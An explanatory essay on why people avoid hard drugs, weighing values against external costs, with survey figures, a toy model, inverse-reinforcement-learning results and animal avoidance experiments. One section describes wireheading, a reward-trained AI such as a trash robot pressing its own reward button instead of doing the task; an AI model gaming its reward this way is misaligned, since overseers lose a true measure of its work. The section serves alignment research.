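# Why values and external costs are hard to separate as explanations of drug avoidance

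## Two explanations of why people avoid drugs

Most people never try cocaine, heroin or other hard drugs. Only 16% of Americans over the age of 12 had used any illicit drug in the previous month, according to a government survey covered in *Federal survey shows promising trends for youth mental health and drug use* (Shastri, 2026). People may avoid drugs because of their values, or because drug use brings arrest, illness, disgrace and other costs. These two common explanations are hard to tell apart because both lead to the same behaviour.

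Suppose a friend offers Anna a line of cocaine at a party and she declines. Her reason may be that cocaine conflicts with things she cares about, such as keeping a clear head, her religion, or being someone who can enjoy an evening without drugs. Or she may half expect to like it and would take it, except that her employer tests for drugs, her father died of a heart attack at fifty, and her sister would be appalled.

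Anna's refusal is consistent with two explanations. On the *value-based explanation*, a person avoids a drug because of what they care about, and would avoid it even if using it had no bad consequences for them. On the *cost-based explanation*, a person avoids a drug because of what using it would bring on them, and would use it if those consequences went away. The explanations differ on what Anna would do at the same party if cocaine were legal, free, harmless to the body and not addictive, if nobody would think less of her for taking it, and if nobody had suffered to produce it. She would still refuse it if the value-based explanation is right, but would take it if the cost-based explanation is right.

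People will often have reasons of both kinds. Anna might have a religious objection and also a drug test on Monday, either of which would be enough to stop her. By the definitions above, her refusal is value-based, because she would still refuse if drug testing ended. But if she lost her faith, she would still refuse because of the test. For a whole population, the question is what proportion of the people who now abstain would still abstain if the external costs went away.

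Criminologists have used a similar division for decades. Grasmick and Green (1980), in *Legal Punishment, Social Disapproval and Internalization as Inhibitors of Illegal Behavior*, treated the threat of punishment, the disapproval of other people and the internalisation of legal norms as separate reasons people obey the law. People *internalise* a rule when they first obey it for its consequences and then come to care about it for its own sake. Grasmick and Green wanted to know whether the effects of the three simply add together. Greenberg (1981), in *Methodological Issues in Survey Research on the Inhibition of Crime*, reanalysed their data and found that it did not support their conclusions.

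### The external costs

An *external cost* is a consequence of drug use that deters people from it. Six come up often: the law, price, illness, addiction, stigma and harm to others.

Breaking drug laws can lead to a fine or prison, and to a criminal record that comes up in job interviews. Price matters most to people with little money, which includes most teenagers. Illness can range from feeling sick for a night to a fatal overdose. *National Survey Results on Drug Use, 1975–2025* (Miech, Johnston and colleagues, University of Michigan, 2025) describes substance use as a leading cause of preventable illness and death, and as largely responsible for Americans being more likely to die before 50 than people in 16 other rich countries.

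Addiction differs from the other costs because it changes what a person will do later. Clinicians define a substance use disorder partly by continued use despite the damage, so someone who worries about addiction is worrying that the other costs may no longer stop them in the future. Nearly 49 million people in the United States had at least one substance use disorder in 2022, according to *Reported use of most drugs remains low among U.S. teens*, a release from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA). Stigma can outlast the drug use that caused it, and NIDA notes that it also makes people with a disorder less likely to seek treatment.

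Harm to others is the hardest item on the list to classify. Miech and colleagues include domestic violence, other violence and crime among the social problems that substance use contributes to, and a cocaine buyer may also think of the people traffickers kill. But this kind of harm deters only someone who cares about the victims. If Anna refuses cocaine because of the killings, she is acting on an admirable value. She would still accept cocaine from a source that hurt nobody, so she objects to a consequence of the drug trade, not to taking the drug. It makes sense to count that consequence as an external cost, since it could in principle disappear, but this doesn't mean that everyone deterred by costs is selfish.

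### Not wanting and resisting

Anna may also turn down the offer simply because cocaine does not appeal to her. In that case, she has no principle against it and has not weighed the risks.

This possibility complicates the thought experiment with the costless party, because an Anna who isn't attracted to the drug would refuse it there, just as she would if her values were holding her back. To separate the two cases, one would have to vary the drug's appeal while keeping the costs at zero. If her friend could promise her the best evening of her life, or offered her fifty dollars to try the drug, Anna might well accept if she was merely uninterested, but not if she had a firm objection, or at least not for fifty dollars.

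Not wanting a drug is also different from resisting it, which means feeling some pull towards the drug and overruling it. People may resist because of a value, like a former user who craves cocaine but turns it down for the sake of a daughter, or because of an external cost, like a commuter who would love a line but has to drive home past the police. Other people hold their values so firmly that the offer doesn't tempt them, and they look the same to an observer as people who find the drug dull. How much effort someone needs to refuse a drug is therefore a poor guide to which explanation is correct.

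Most people who have no interest in cocaine have never taken it. Their indifference cannot come from experience of the drug, so it presumably comes in part from what they have seen happen to other people and from what parents, teachers and newspapers have told them.

### What abstention figures look like

The best-known figures on abstention among young Americans come from Monitoring the Future, a survey that the University of Michigan has run every year since 1975 with NIDA funding. It began with 12th graders, who are mostly 17 or 18, and added 8th and 10th graders in 1991. For each grade, the researchers sort schools in the 48 contiguous states into 70 groups by region, size and how urban the area is, and draw schools at random from each group. Usually every student in the grade fills in the questionnaire, on a tablet or a computer. NIDA reported that the team collected 23,726 responses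 from 270 schools between February and June 2025.

Miech and colleagues count students as abstaining if they used no alcohol, marijuana, cigarettes or nicotine vapes. The table gives the share who abstained over the past 30 days and over their lifetimes, with the earliest figures for comparison.

| Grade | Past 30 days, 2025 | Past 30 days, first measured | Lifetime, 2025 | Lifetime, first measured |
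|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8th | 91% | 69% (1991) | 73% | 25% (1991) |
| 10th | 82% | 51% (1991) | 61% | 13% (1991) |
| 12th | 66% | 24% (1976) | 41% | 5% (1976) |

None of these three substances is a hard drug, and adults can buy alcohol and nicotine legally. Use of hard drugs is far rarer. In the 12 months before the 2025 survey, 1.4% of 12th graders had used cocaine, up from 0.9% a year earlier, and 0.9% had used heroin, up from 0.2%. All these figures depend on students telling the truth, and a classroom survey misses those who have dropped out.

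Even if every answer were accurate, the figures would fit every explanation so far. The 66% of 12th graders who abstained could all have done so out of firm conviction, out of fear of their parents, the police or liver damage, or because they find beer and vapes unappealing. Some may never have been offered any drugs. The group is surely a mixture, but the percentage doesn't show the proportions.

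The rise from 24% to 66% over time does not settle the matter either. Researchers and journalists have proposed several causes for the recent declines in use, and most have little to do with what a student values. Use fell sharply between 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic kept teenagers at home and made drugs harder to get. Miech and colleagues suggest that the pandemic may also have broken up the groups of friends in which older students pass drug use on to younger ones. Douglas Smith, a University of Illinois researcher interviewed for NewsNation's *Teen drug use remains low*, pointed out that teenagers can now spend time with their friends online, where they can't share alcohol. ABC News' *Why alcohol and drug use may be declining among young Americans* (2026) raised public health campaigns as another possible cause, in connection with similar declines in federal data. A campaign might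 work by frightening people or by changing what they think is right, so even good evidence that campaigns caused the decline would not show which explanation is correct.

Scarcity can greatly reduce drug use without a shift in attitudes against the drug. The share of 12th graders who saw great risk in LSD dropped during the 1990s, which should have encouraged use. But use fell steeply after 2001, and Monitoring the Future (2025) suggests that a sharp drop in the drug's availability may have played a key role.

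### Reward, reinforcement learning and wireheading

The same puzzle has come up in artificial intelligence, because many AI systems learn from reward. A *reward* here is a number that a system receives after it acts, and *reinforcement learning* is training in which behaviour followed by reward becomes more likely. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Turner (2022) gives the example of a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a trash can. After each press, the learning algorithm estimates which of the robot's internal steps led to the press and strengthens them, so the robot becomes more likely to pick up the next piece of trash. Calling this reward doesn't imply that the robot feels pleasure. In Turner's similar account of human learning, the taste of pizza releases reward in the brain, and the thoughts that led to the pizza shop become more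 likely to recur.

*Wireheading* means obtaining the reward signal directly instead of doing what it was meant to reward. The robot would be wireheading if it pressed the button itself and left the trash on the floor. The name refers to running a wire into a brain's reward circuits. Cocaine is close to a chemical version of this, since it acts on those circuits without the food, company or success that normally activates them.

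Some learning methods would lead to the drug every time. Turner discusses one called value iteration, in which an algorithm keeps a table estimating how much reward can be had from each possible situation. It updates the table repeatedly, each time passing some of a situation's value back to the situations that lead to it. If there is an enormous reward, such as cocaine, on the far side of the world, then after enough rounds the high estimate spreads back to the learner's current situation. A learner that always moves towards the highest estimate will then cross the world to get the cocaine.

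People do not work like this. Turner argues that the mathematical guarantee holds only under conditions that real life does not meet. A creature that tried every possible action would soon die, so real learners leave most actions untried, and someone who never takes cocaine never gets the reward that would reinforce taking it. Turner also guesses that people decline on purpose because they learn through reward to care about particular things, such as dogs, and these values count against becoming the person that wireheading would make them. That explanation is based on values, but it depends on one of the external costs. It applies to a drug that would take over a person's life, but it gives Anna no reason to refuse one that would leave her caring about her dog as much as before.

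Human brains learn partly from reward, yet most people turn down drugs that would supply it directly, which is why people who study AI ask what makes humans abstain. If people abstain because of their values, a system trained by reward might also acquire values that stop it from seeking reward directly. If they abstain mainly because they fear prison and overdoses, their example is weak evidence about a machine that faces neither.

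### Where the values come from

Anna's values may themselves come from costs, so her refusal need not be explained by only one of the two. She may object to cocaine because at fifteen she watched a cousin lose his job, his marriage and most of his teeth, or because her parents, who were afraid of the police, taught her that drugs are for other kinds of people. She may still hold the attitude even if she has forgotten these lessons. Psychologists would call this a *learned aversion*, a dislike of drug use that comes from costs a person has suffered, seen or heard about.

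Something similar may have happened with alcohol among a generation of American students. In 1981, 16% of 12th graders disapproved of people trying even one or two drinks. Many states raised their minimum drinking age between 1981 and 1987, and disapproval has stayed between 22% and 32% since 1989. The researchers at Monitoring the Future think the new laws probably contributed, because every later class of 12th graders grew up under them. Campaigns against drunk driving ran in the same years and probably helped too, so the evidence is only suggestive. If the researchers are right, though, a legal penalty helped to produce a moral judgement, and some students would have kept that judgement even if the penalty had been removed.

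The two explanations are hard to separate because past costs may have produced present values. This is a *confound*, a link between two possible causes that stops an observation from showing which one is responsible. Anna could turn down cocaine at the costless party with complete sincerity and still be refusing because of costs she learned about twenty years earlier.

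## Why observed avoidance cannot be divided between values and costs

Anna's old lessons about cocaine are an example of costs turning into values. Values also create some of the costs of drug use and determine how much other costs matter. Measuring the costs and subtracting them from observed avoidance therefore cannot isolate the effect of values.

### Three links between values and costs

Experiencing costs can change what a person values. Besides cases like Anna's, there are experiments that produced lasting aversions in animals and people by following a taste or a sight with something unpleasant.

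Stigma turns one person's values into another person's costs. Anna's sister thinks taking cocaine is wrong, so using it would mean an awkward Christmas for Anna and perhaps no more visits from her nephews. Some legal costs also come from other people's values, since legislators may ban a drug because they or their voters disapprove of it.

The costless party is easy to imagine for one evening on which nobody would think less of Anna, but much harder to imagine for a whole country. To free Anna from stigma, her sister would have to stop disapproving of drug use. But we also want to know whether her sister would abstain with her current values, which include that disapproval. Everyone would therefore have to keep disapproving without imposing a cost on anyone else. This is only possible if people can take drugs in complete secrecy, so that nobody finds out who has taken them.

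A person's own values also determine which consequences deter them. Suppose a cocaine user reads about the people traffickers kill, starts to care about them, and stops buying. His refusal counts as cost-based because harm to others is an external cost. But the killings were already happening, and only his values changed. Self-interested reasons for avoiding drugs also depend on values. The threat of losing custody deters a parent who wants to keep the child, and the threat of a criminal record deters people who want jobs that require a background check.

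Past costs shape what Anna values now. Her present values and the present costs both lead her to refuse, and her values affect how much some of those costs bother her. Other people's values formed in the same way, and those values contribute to the stigma and laws she faces. An observer sees only her refusal. Past and present costs also tend to occur together, because most people who grew up under strict drug laws still live under them. So the people who have had the most opportunity to learn an aversion often face the highest costs today.

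### A worked example

A small model shows how misleading the refusal can be. Suppose a drug gives a pleasure worth 3 and has an external cost of 4. People also have a learned aversion to the drug, and they use it only if the pleasure exceeds the cost and the aversion combined. The aversion starts at 0, and each year it moves a fifth of the way from its current level to the current cost. It is 0.8 after one year, 1.44 after two years, and 4 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) after *n* years. The numbers are arbitrary, but the pattern does not depend much on them.

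| Years under the cost | Learned aversion | Pleasure minus aversion | If the cost disappeared now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 | Uses |
| 5 | 2.69 | 0.31 | Uses |
| 6 | 2.95 | 0.05 | Uses |
| 7 | 3.16 | −0.16 | Abstains |
| 10 | 3.57 | −0.57 | Abstains |

Suppose Ben has lived under the cost for five years and Carla for ten. Neither has taken the drug, because the cost of 4 is enough to stop them even without any aversion. No record of their behaviour up to this point would distinguish them.

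When the cost disappears, Ben starts using the drug because the pleasure of 3 is greater than his aversion of 2.69. Carla still abstains because her aversion is 3.57. Ben's avoidance was cost-based, while Carla passes the test for a value because she refuses the drug even without the cost. But they started with the same tastes and learned in the same way, and the only difference between them is that Carla spent five more years under the cost.

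Once the cost is gone, Carla's aversion moves a fifth of the way towards 0 each year. After a year it has fallen to 2.86, and she starts using. Even someone whose aversion had risen all the way to 4 would start using after two years, when it would be 2.56. A researcher who interviewed Carla six months after the change would conclude that her values had kept her off the drug, while one who interviewed her a year later would conclude that they hadn't.

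The outcome is very different if aversion fades only through contact with the drug, much as a fear of dogs may fade only around dogs. Ben takes the drug, nothing bad happens, and his aversion wears off. Carla never takes it, so nothing corrects her aversion. It stays at 3.57, and a temporary cost has led her to abstain permanently.

### Why there is no fixed share

The share of Carla's avoidance that is due to her values during her tenth year under the cost depends on how it is measured. Her aversion makes up 3.57 of the 7.57 in total deterrence, or 47%, but she did not need all of that deterrence to refuse. Removing either the cost or the aversion alone that year would still have left her abstaining, so by that standard neither contributed anything. If the cost had never existed, she would have had no aversion and would have used the drug from the start, so by that standard the cost is responsible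 for all of her avoidance.

Assigning each cause a share of an outcome makes sense when the causes' effects add up. Suppose a tax alone makes a man drink two fewer glasses a week, his religion alone makes him drink three fewer, and the two together make him drink five fewer. The tax then accounts for two fifths of the reduction, regardless of which came first. Economists call this property *separability*, meaning that the effect of an incentive does not depend on a person's values, and vice versa. Grasmick and Green were asking, in effect, whether their three deterrents were separable.

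Refusing a drug is all or nothing, so separability fails for Carla if either deterrent alone is enough to stop her. It often fails for behavior measured in amounts too. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) reviewed fifty economic experiments in which participants could help or harm one another, and found failures of separability in every type of game covered. Incentives weakened people's social motives more often than they strengthened them.

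In one of those experiments, the share of giving due to values depended on the size of a bonus. Irlenbusch and Ruchala had 192 German students contribute to a common project, sometimes with a bonus for whoever contributed most. Purely self-interested students would have given 25 units without a bonus and 50 with a high one. The students gave 37 and 53. Their social motives therefore added 12 units when there was no bonus, about a third of what they gave, but only 3 units when the bonus was high, too few to distinguish from zero.

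An incentive can also strengthen values. In an experiment by Cardenas, Colombian villagers drew on a simulated shared resource and took 44% less than would have earned them the most. When they faced a small fine for taking too much, they took 55% less than self-interested players would have.

None of this is evidence about drugs, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes warn that social motives are especially likely to matter in such games. But a drug law could plausibly have either effect. A teenager might come to see cocaine as merely forbidden rather than wrong, or she might take the law as a sign that the adults around her really think cocaine is wrong.

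### Other people's disapproval

Stigma raises a separate difficulty, because people who live near each other tend to behave alike. If hardly anyone in Anna's town takes cocaine, each resident may be responding to the disapproval of the others, or they may all have had similar upbringings and would abstain whatever their neighbours thought.

The economist Manski (1991) called this the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. A later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006), compared it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. Someone who knew nothing about optics could watch for years without learning whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

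Suppose each person's total reluctance to use a drug equals their own reluctance, *g*, plus a fraction *b* of the average total reluctance in the town. If everyone in the town has the same *g*, the average must equal *g* / (1 − *b*). A researcher who measures an average of 10 can't work out *g* and *b* from it. The residents might ignore each other, so that *g* is 10 and *b* is 0, or *g* might be 5 and *b* 0.5, or *g* might be 2 and *b* 0.8.

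If a campaign raised everyone's own reluctance by 1, the average would rise by 1 in the town where people ignore each other, by 2 where *b* is a half, and by 5 where *b* is 0.8. The same multiplication would apply to a loss of conviction, so a small change in private values could lead to a large fall in stigma.

More data of the same kind would not help. Manski showed that the group's influence cannot be recovered if the characteristics that define the group completely determine those that directly affect behaviour, or if the two sets are unrelated. Recovering it may be possible when they overlap moderately, provided that the researcher already knows whose opinions people pay attention to. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from experiments that randomly assign people to groups, or from asking people why they act as they do.

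### Explaining abstention without values

Some economists would leave values out of the explanation. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explaining differences in behaviour by prices and incomes. They used "price" broadly, to include time, skill and the future consequences of a choice.

Heroin was one of Stigler and Becker's hard cases, because people usually say that addicts have acquired a taste for it. Stigler and Becker supposed instead that people use heroin to produce euphoria, and that each dose raises the future price of euphoria by making it harder to produce. An addict may then take more and more of the drug and enjoy it less, with no change in taste. A person with exactly the same tastes as an addict may take no heroin at all, only because they foresee the addiction.

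This approach is a useful discipline. Anyone who explains abstention by values can stop looking after checking the obvious costs, and may miss a cost that the abstainer had in mind. Stigler and Becker called differences in taste "a convenient crutch" for an analysis that has got stuck.

But Stigler and Becker's approach can accommodate almost any observation. Carla's aversion of 3.57 could be a taste, or it could be a kind of accumulated capital that raises her cost of enjoying the drug, and the arithmetic is the same either way. Stigler and Becker acknowledged that their thesis could not be proved directly and asked readers to judge it by its usefulness. Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014), in a paper also called *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, ran an experiment that randomly changed the opportunities open to people. They found considerable differences between individuals in their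 confidence and in their attitudes to risk and competition. This makes it seem unlikely that people literally have identical tastes, although the experiment did not involve drugs.

### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Computer scientists have studied the general version of this problem. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an algorithm starts from behaviour and tries to work out the reward behind it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the rewards under which a given pattern of behaviour would be best, and found that there are usually too many to single one out.

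Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the central theorem. Observed behaviour π is the best possible exactly when, for every alternative action *a*,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward in each situation, P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving from one situation to another under the observed behaviour and under the alternative, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The condition means that nobody could gain by switching to the alternative for one step and then returning to the observed behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it, because someone who cares about nothing can't gain by changing what they do.

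In the drug example, a refusal at a cost of 4 shows only that pleasure minus aversion is no more than 4. This is true of Ben and Carla. It is also true of a man who finds the drug slightly unpleasant (pleasure −1, aversion 0) and a woman who would love it but strongly objects to it (pleasure 9, aversion 10).

One remedy is to observe the same person under different conditions. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can freely choose the environment needs only a few trials to learn as much about the reward as can be learned from behaviour. Lowering the cost step by step would show the cost at which Ben gives in, and therefore that the drug's net appeal to him is 0.31. This method would not distinguish the bored man from the woman with the strong objection, since both have a net appeal of −1 and would behave identically at every cost. The experimenter would have to change the drug itself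 to tell them apart.

The proof also assumes that the person chooses optimally and that the reward stays fixed from one trial to the next. Carla's reward changes, because every year under the cost changes her aversion. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that observing several people in different environments can sometimes recover a reward up to a constant, but only if they all share the same reward. People with different histories of drug costs may well have different rewards.

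The problem gets much worse if we don't assume that people choose well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, including any biases. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. Anna may care about nothing and refuse cocaine by reflex, she may find whatever she does rewarding, or she may hate all her choices and reliably pick the worst option. Reversing both what she wants and how she plans in a sensible account of her even gives another account that fits her behaviour just as well.

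Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out these absurd accounts. They measured an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Given a reasonable choice of programming language, they found that the absurd accounts are about as simple as any account can be, and that the reversed account is about as simple as the original. They also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the sensible account is more complicated than the absurd ones.

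A complete record of what Anna would do in every situation would include the costless party, so it would show whether she refuses there, but not whether she does so out of conviction, habit or error. Error is a realistic possibility. Someone who greatly overestimates the chance of a fatal overdose will behave like someone with a strong moral objection, even after the drug has become safe, if they don't believe the change.

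People judge each other's motives every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, assumptions they could not have learned from observing behaviour alone. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that nobody can realistically remove all the ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

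### A design that would separate the explanations

The best evidence would come from varying past and present costs independently, which requires four groups of people, ideally formed at random. The table gives each group's situation and what a person like Carla would do in it. The pleasure is 3 in every group, the present cost is either 4 or 0, and the person has spent either ten years under the cost or none.

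| | Costs now | No costs now |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs in the past** | Ordinary life for most people. Abstains. | A cost has just disappeared. Abstains, at least at first. |
| **No costs in the past** | A cost has just appeared. Abstains. | Drug use has never had a cost. Uses. |

Researchers can learn very little from people for whom drug use carried external costs in the past and still does, because values and costs both predict that they will abstain. Nearly all the figures on abstention come from this group.

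When the external costs of using a drug disappear, what people who avoided it do next shows whether anything besides the present cost was holding them back. If they start using it, the cost was necessary to their avoidance. If they still abstain, they may have a learned aversion or a value with some other source, or the drug may not appeal to them.

To measure how much a cost deters drug use by itself, researchers can compare people who face a new cost but have not learned from an earlier one with people who have never faced any cost. People in the second group who abstain do so for reasons unrelated to costs, such as religious conviction or lack of interest. Without the uninterested, these abstainers are the closest to a pure case of avoidance based on values.

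The table allows two useful comparisons. A *cost-removal test* removes a present cost for people with a given past to see whether they still abstain. A *history comparison* compares people who face the same present costs but learned about drugs under different costs. It works best when present costs are low. At a cost of 4, people abstain whether or not they have an aversion, so history would wrongly appear to make no difference.

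In the table, removing the cost has no effect on abstention among people who have lived with it for ten years, but ends abstention among people who never have. A researcher who studied only the first group would wrongly conclude that present costs are irrelevant, and one who studied only the second would wrongly conclude that they explain all abstention.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe a cost-removal test involving pasta. After moving to Italy, they ate much more pasta than before and wondered whether they had acquired a taste for it or were just doing as the Italians do. They could find out by seeing what they ate after returning to Bogotá or Santa Fe. They treat effects that outlast an incentive as a sign that the incentive has changed people's preferences, but note that other explanations are usually possible.

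Drugs complicate the tests further. A few months of continued abstention is weak evidence of a lasting value, as Carla's case shows. Removing a cost can also change people's opinions directly. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes found that incentives convey information about the people who impose them and about appropriate behaviour, and repealing a drug law could convey such information too. Some people might start using drugs because the government no longer seemed to object, rather than because they no longer feared arrest.

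The hardest group to find is people who grew up where drug use had no external costs. Even children who have never met a drug user hear stories about drug users. Researchers cannot randomly assign children to grow up in a country where heroin is harmless, and people who grew up with fewer costs usually differ in other ways too.

### Whether a value born of costs is a real value

Suppose Carla still abstains twenty years after the cost disappeared. A critic might say that she is acting on an old fear of that cost, not on a value.

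The psychologist Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but stop depending on them, so that the remaining bond is "historical, not functional". In one of his examples, which is close to Carla's case, a young mother doesn't want her child and looks after it only because she fears the law and her neighbours' criticism. With practice she comes to love the child. Years later the child has turned out badly and the neighbours criticise her for being too indulgent, but she stands by it. Few people would call her devotion fake, even though external costs created it.

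*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives a possible mechanism. In reinforcement learning, a *value function* estimates how much future reward a situation is likely to lead to. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that cover situations in which people have received rewards, and that people come to value these concepts for their own sake. People may experience the estimates as feelings. Someone assaulted on a street can come to dread the street, and the dread may spread to the routes that lead there. Some of these values are instrumental and lose their appeal when the original reward stops, while others are intrinsic and persist.

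If Sotala is right, kindness, loyalty and a love of music also grew out of past rewards and punishments. If that origin disqualifies Carla's aversion as a value, as the critic argues, it disqualifies them too. Sotala acknowledges that the theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, so it gives this reply to the critic only modest support.

The critic still has a point, because persistence is not enough to make something a value. Allport's principle covers phobias and nervous habits as well as a mother's love. In one experiment Allport cites, Olson put an irritant on rats' ears. A month later, the rats were still scratching far more than usual, though a microscope showed no trace of irritation. If Carla's aversion lasts only because she never goes near the drug, it may be more like the scratching. She could be acting on an estimate of a danger that no longer exists, because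 she has had no occasion to update it.

The psychologist William McDougall asked why well-practised skills such as walking don't become powerful motives if means can become ends, as Allport claimed. Allport answered that only unfinished activities become such motives, and that art, science, religion and love remain motives because nobody ever completes them. Declining cocaine is not much of a project in itself, so Allport's account fits better when abstaining is part of something larger that a person continues to work at, such as a faith or a career.

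What a person thinks of their own aversion may be a better guide to whether it is a value than how long it lasts. Sotala objects to defining values by choices alone because people can have desires they don't want, as when someone addicted to a drug wishes they didn't want it. Someone who abstains may likewise have an aversion they don't want. Suppose Carla learned that the drug was now harmless. If she wished she could get over her nerves and try it, her aversion would be a leftover fear. If she was glad to be someone who doesn't take drugs, it would be reasonable to call her aversion a value, even though ten years of external costs had produced it.

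## Experiments on how aversion is learned from costs

In the worked example, Carla's aversion grew and faded by an arbitrary rule. Laboratory experiments can show how real aversions behave, because the experimenter controls when a cost starts and stops. For example, they can test what happens to an aversion once the cost has definitely gone, which is rarely possible in ordinary life. Most of these experiments used electric shocks on rats or dogs, and few involved drugs, so they bear on Anna's refusal only by analogy.

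### Avoidance that outlasts the danger

In 1953 the psychologists Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne described how dogs learned to avoid a severe shock. Each dog stood in a box divided in half by a barrier. A signal came on, and some seconds later a current ran through the floor on the dog's side. At first the dog scrambled over the barrier only when the shock began, but it soon started jumping when the signal came on and avoided the shock altogether. Solomon wrote in a later review, *Punishment* (1964), that many dogs began jumping reliably after only 5 to 15 training trials.

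Solomon, Wynne and their colleague Leon Kamin then ran a cost-removal test by switching off the shock but still giving the signal. Many of the dogs kept jumping for hundreds of trials.

Orval Mowrer's two-stage theory of avoidance, the leading one at the time, had trouble explaining this. Mowrer proposed that an animal first learns to fear the signal, then learns to jump because jumping takes it away from the signal and relieves the fear. If so, a dog that lost its fear should stop jumping. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which Solomon's group tested this by repeatedly sounding a buzzer without any shock, which usually reduces fear. The dogs still jumped when they heard the buzzer. Someone who calmly turns down cocaine may likewise be acting on what they learned from past costs, even if no fear remains.

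The dogs persisted partly because jumping kept them from finding out that the shock was off. A dog that jumped would feel no shock whether it was on or off, so it could discover the change only by staying put.

People get stuck in the same way. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes a patient who avoided coffee shops because she believed that everyone in them was very well dressed and would mock her clothes. Her therapist suggested an experiment, so she stood outside a coffee shop for an hour, out of view, and wrote down what people were wearing. Most were dressed casually, and learning this was enough for her to start going in.

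Moutoussis and colleagues add that avoidance can slow the correction of a belief but can't strengthen it. Staying away from cocaine could therefore preserve a fear of it for years, but something else must have caused the fear. Rodents do eventually stop avoiding a danger that no longer exists, after roughly 270 trials according to Moutoussis and colleagues.

Avoidance may last longer the longer it has been practiced. *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* compared rats trained for 8 days to avoid a shock by stepping onto a platform with rats trained for 20. For the next four days, the researchers played the warning tone without the shock and blocked the platform with Plexiglas. The groups froze equally at first, but the 20-day rats froze more at the end. They also avoided more persistently. The difference between the groups resembles the one between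 Ben and Carla, who had lived under the cost for longer.

Avoidance can persist for reasons other than lingering fear. In *Persistent active avoidance correlates with activity in prelimbic cortex and ventral striatum*, the researchers took the platform away and played the tone without shocks until it barely interrupted the rats' bar-pressing for food, which took three to five sessions. When the platform came back, some of the rats still climbed onto it at the tone.

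But these results do not hold for every animal. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* reports three experiments comparing rats that could avoid shocks with a matched group that could not. Both groups lost their fear of the tone at a similar rate. Few of the rats became persistent avoiders, compared with about a quarter in other studies. So learned avoidance does not always persist after the danger ends, even in one species doing one task.

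The evidence from humans is more limited. Krypotos and colleagues showed volunteers pictures of two shapes, one of which always came with a shock. They then detached the electrodes and asked the volunteers to move towards or away from each shape on a screen. People were faster at avoiding the shape that had come with shocks, and at approaching the safe one, than at doing the reverse, even though they could see that they could no longer be shocked. But this was a difference in reaction times shortly after the shocks, and it doesn't show that a learned aversion could lead someone to refuse a drug for twenty years.

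### Does the action still depend on its consequence?

An animal that keeps avoiding a danger may still expect harm, or it may act out of habit without expecting anything in particular. Psychologists distinguish these possibilities with an *outcome devaluation test*, in which they change how good or bad a consequence is and check whether the action that used to produce it also changes.

In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Away from the lever, they gave some of the rats pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. Other rats received the pellets and the injection at separate times. After several rounds, the rats made ill after eating pellets ate far fewer of them.

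The rats then had access to the lever again, but pressing it delivered nothing. If it had delivered pellets, a rat could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something disgusting. Without pellets, it could hold back only by combining its knowledge that pressing produced pellets with its knowledge that pellets were now unpleasant. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less, so their pressing depended on how much they currently liked the pellets. Adams (1982) found that this could change with practice. Rats that had earned many more pellets before the illness kept pressing out of habit, at much the same rate as rats that still liked the pellets.

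The experiment also shows that a cost can change what an animal likes. In later tests the rat no longer wanted the pellets, even though the injections had stopped and eating one would have done it no harm. A single bout of illness can produce such an aversion. Many people have felt a similar aversion to a drink that once made them sick.

Applying the test to drug avoidance would require devaluing a cost instead of a reward. Suppose that Anna's employer stops testing for drugs and she believes it. If she accepts cocaine the next time it is offered, her refusals depended on the drug testing. If she still refuses, they did not depend on it, but she could be acting from either habit or conviction, as at the costless party.

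Gillan and colleagues (2014), in *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, ran something close to this test. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder and healthy volunteers pressed pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists. After long training, the researchers disconnected one wrist from the shock machine. The patients kept pressing the pedal for that wrist more than the volunteers did.

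Habit is still an unlikely explanation of most drug avoidance. Habits need repetition, and Anna may have been offered cocaine four times in her life. Even with plenty of repetition, they are hard to produce in healthy people. De Wit and colleagues (2018) tried five times to create habits by training people for longer, as Adams had done with rats, and failed each time. The sick rats are probably a better model for Anna than the overtrained ones, since a person can come to dislike something after very few experiences of it.

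### Punishing animals for taking drugs

In *Reinstatement of Punishment-Suppressed Opioid Self-Administration in Rats*, Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2003) punished rats with shocks for taking the opioid remifentanil. The shocks suppressed the drug-taking, but it could return afterwards. Researchers had usually made rats abstain by disconnecting the drug. Punishment is closer to human abstinence, because people generally quit while the drug is still available, to avoid its consequences.

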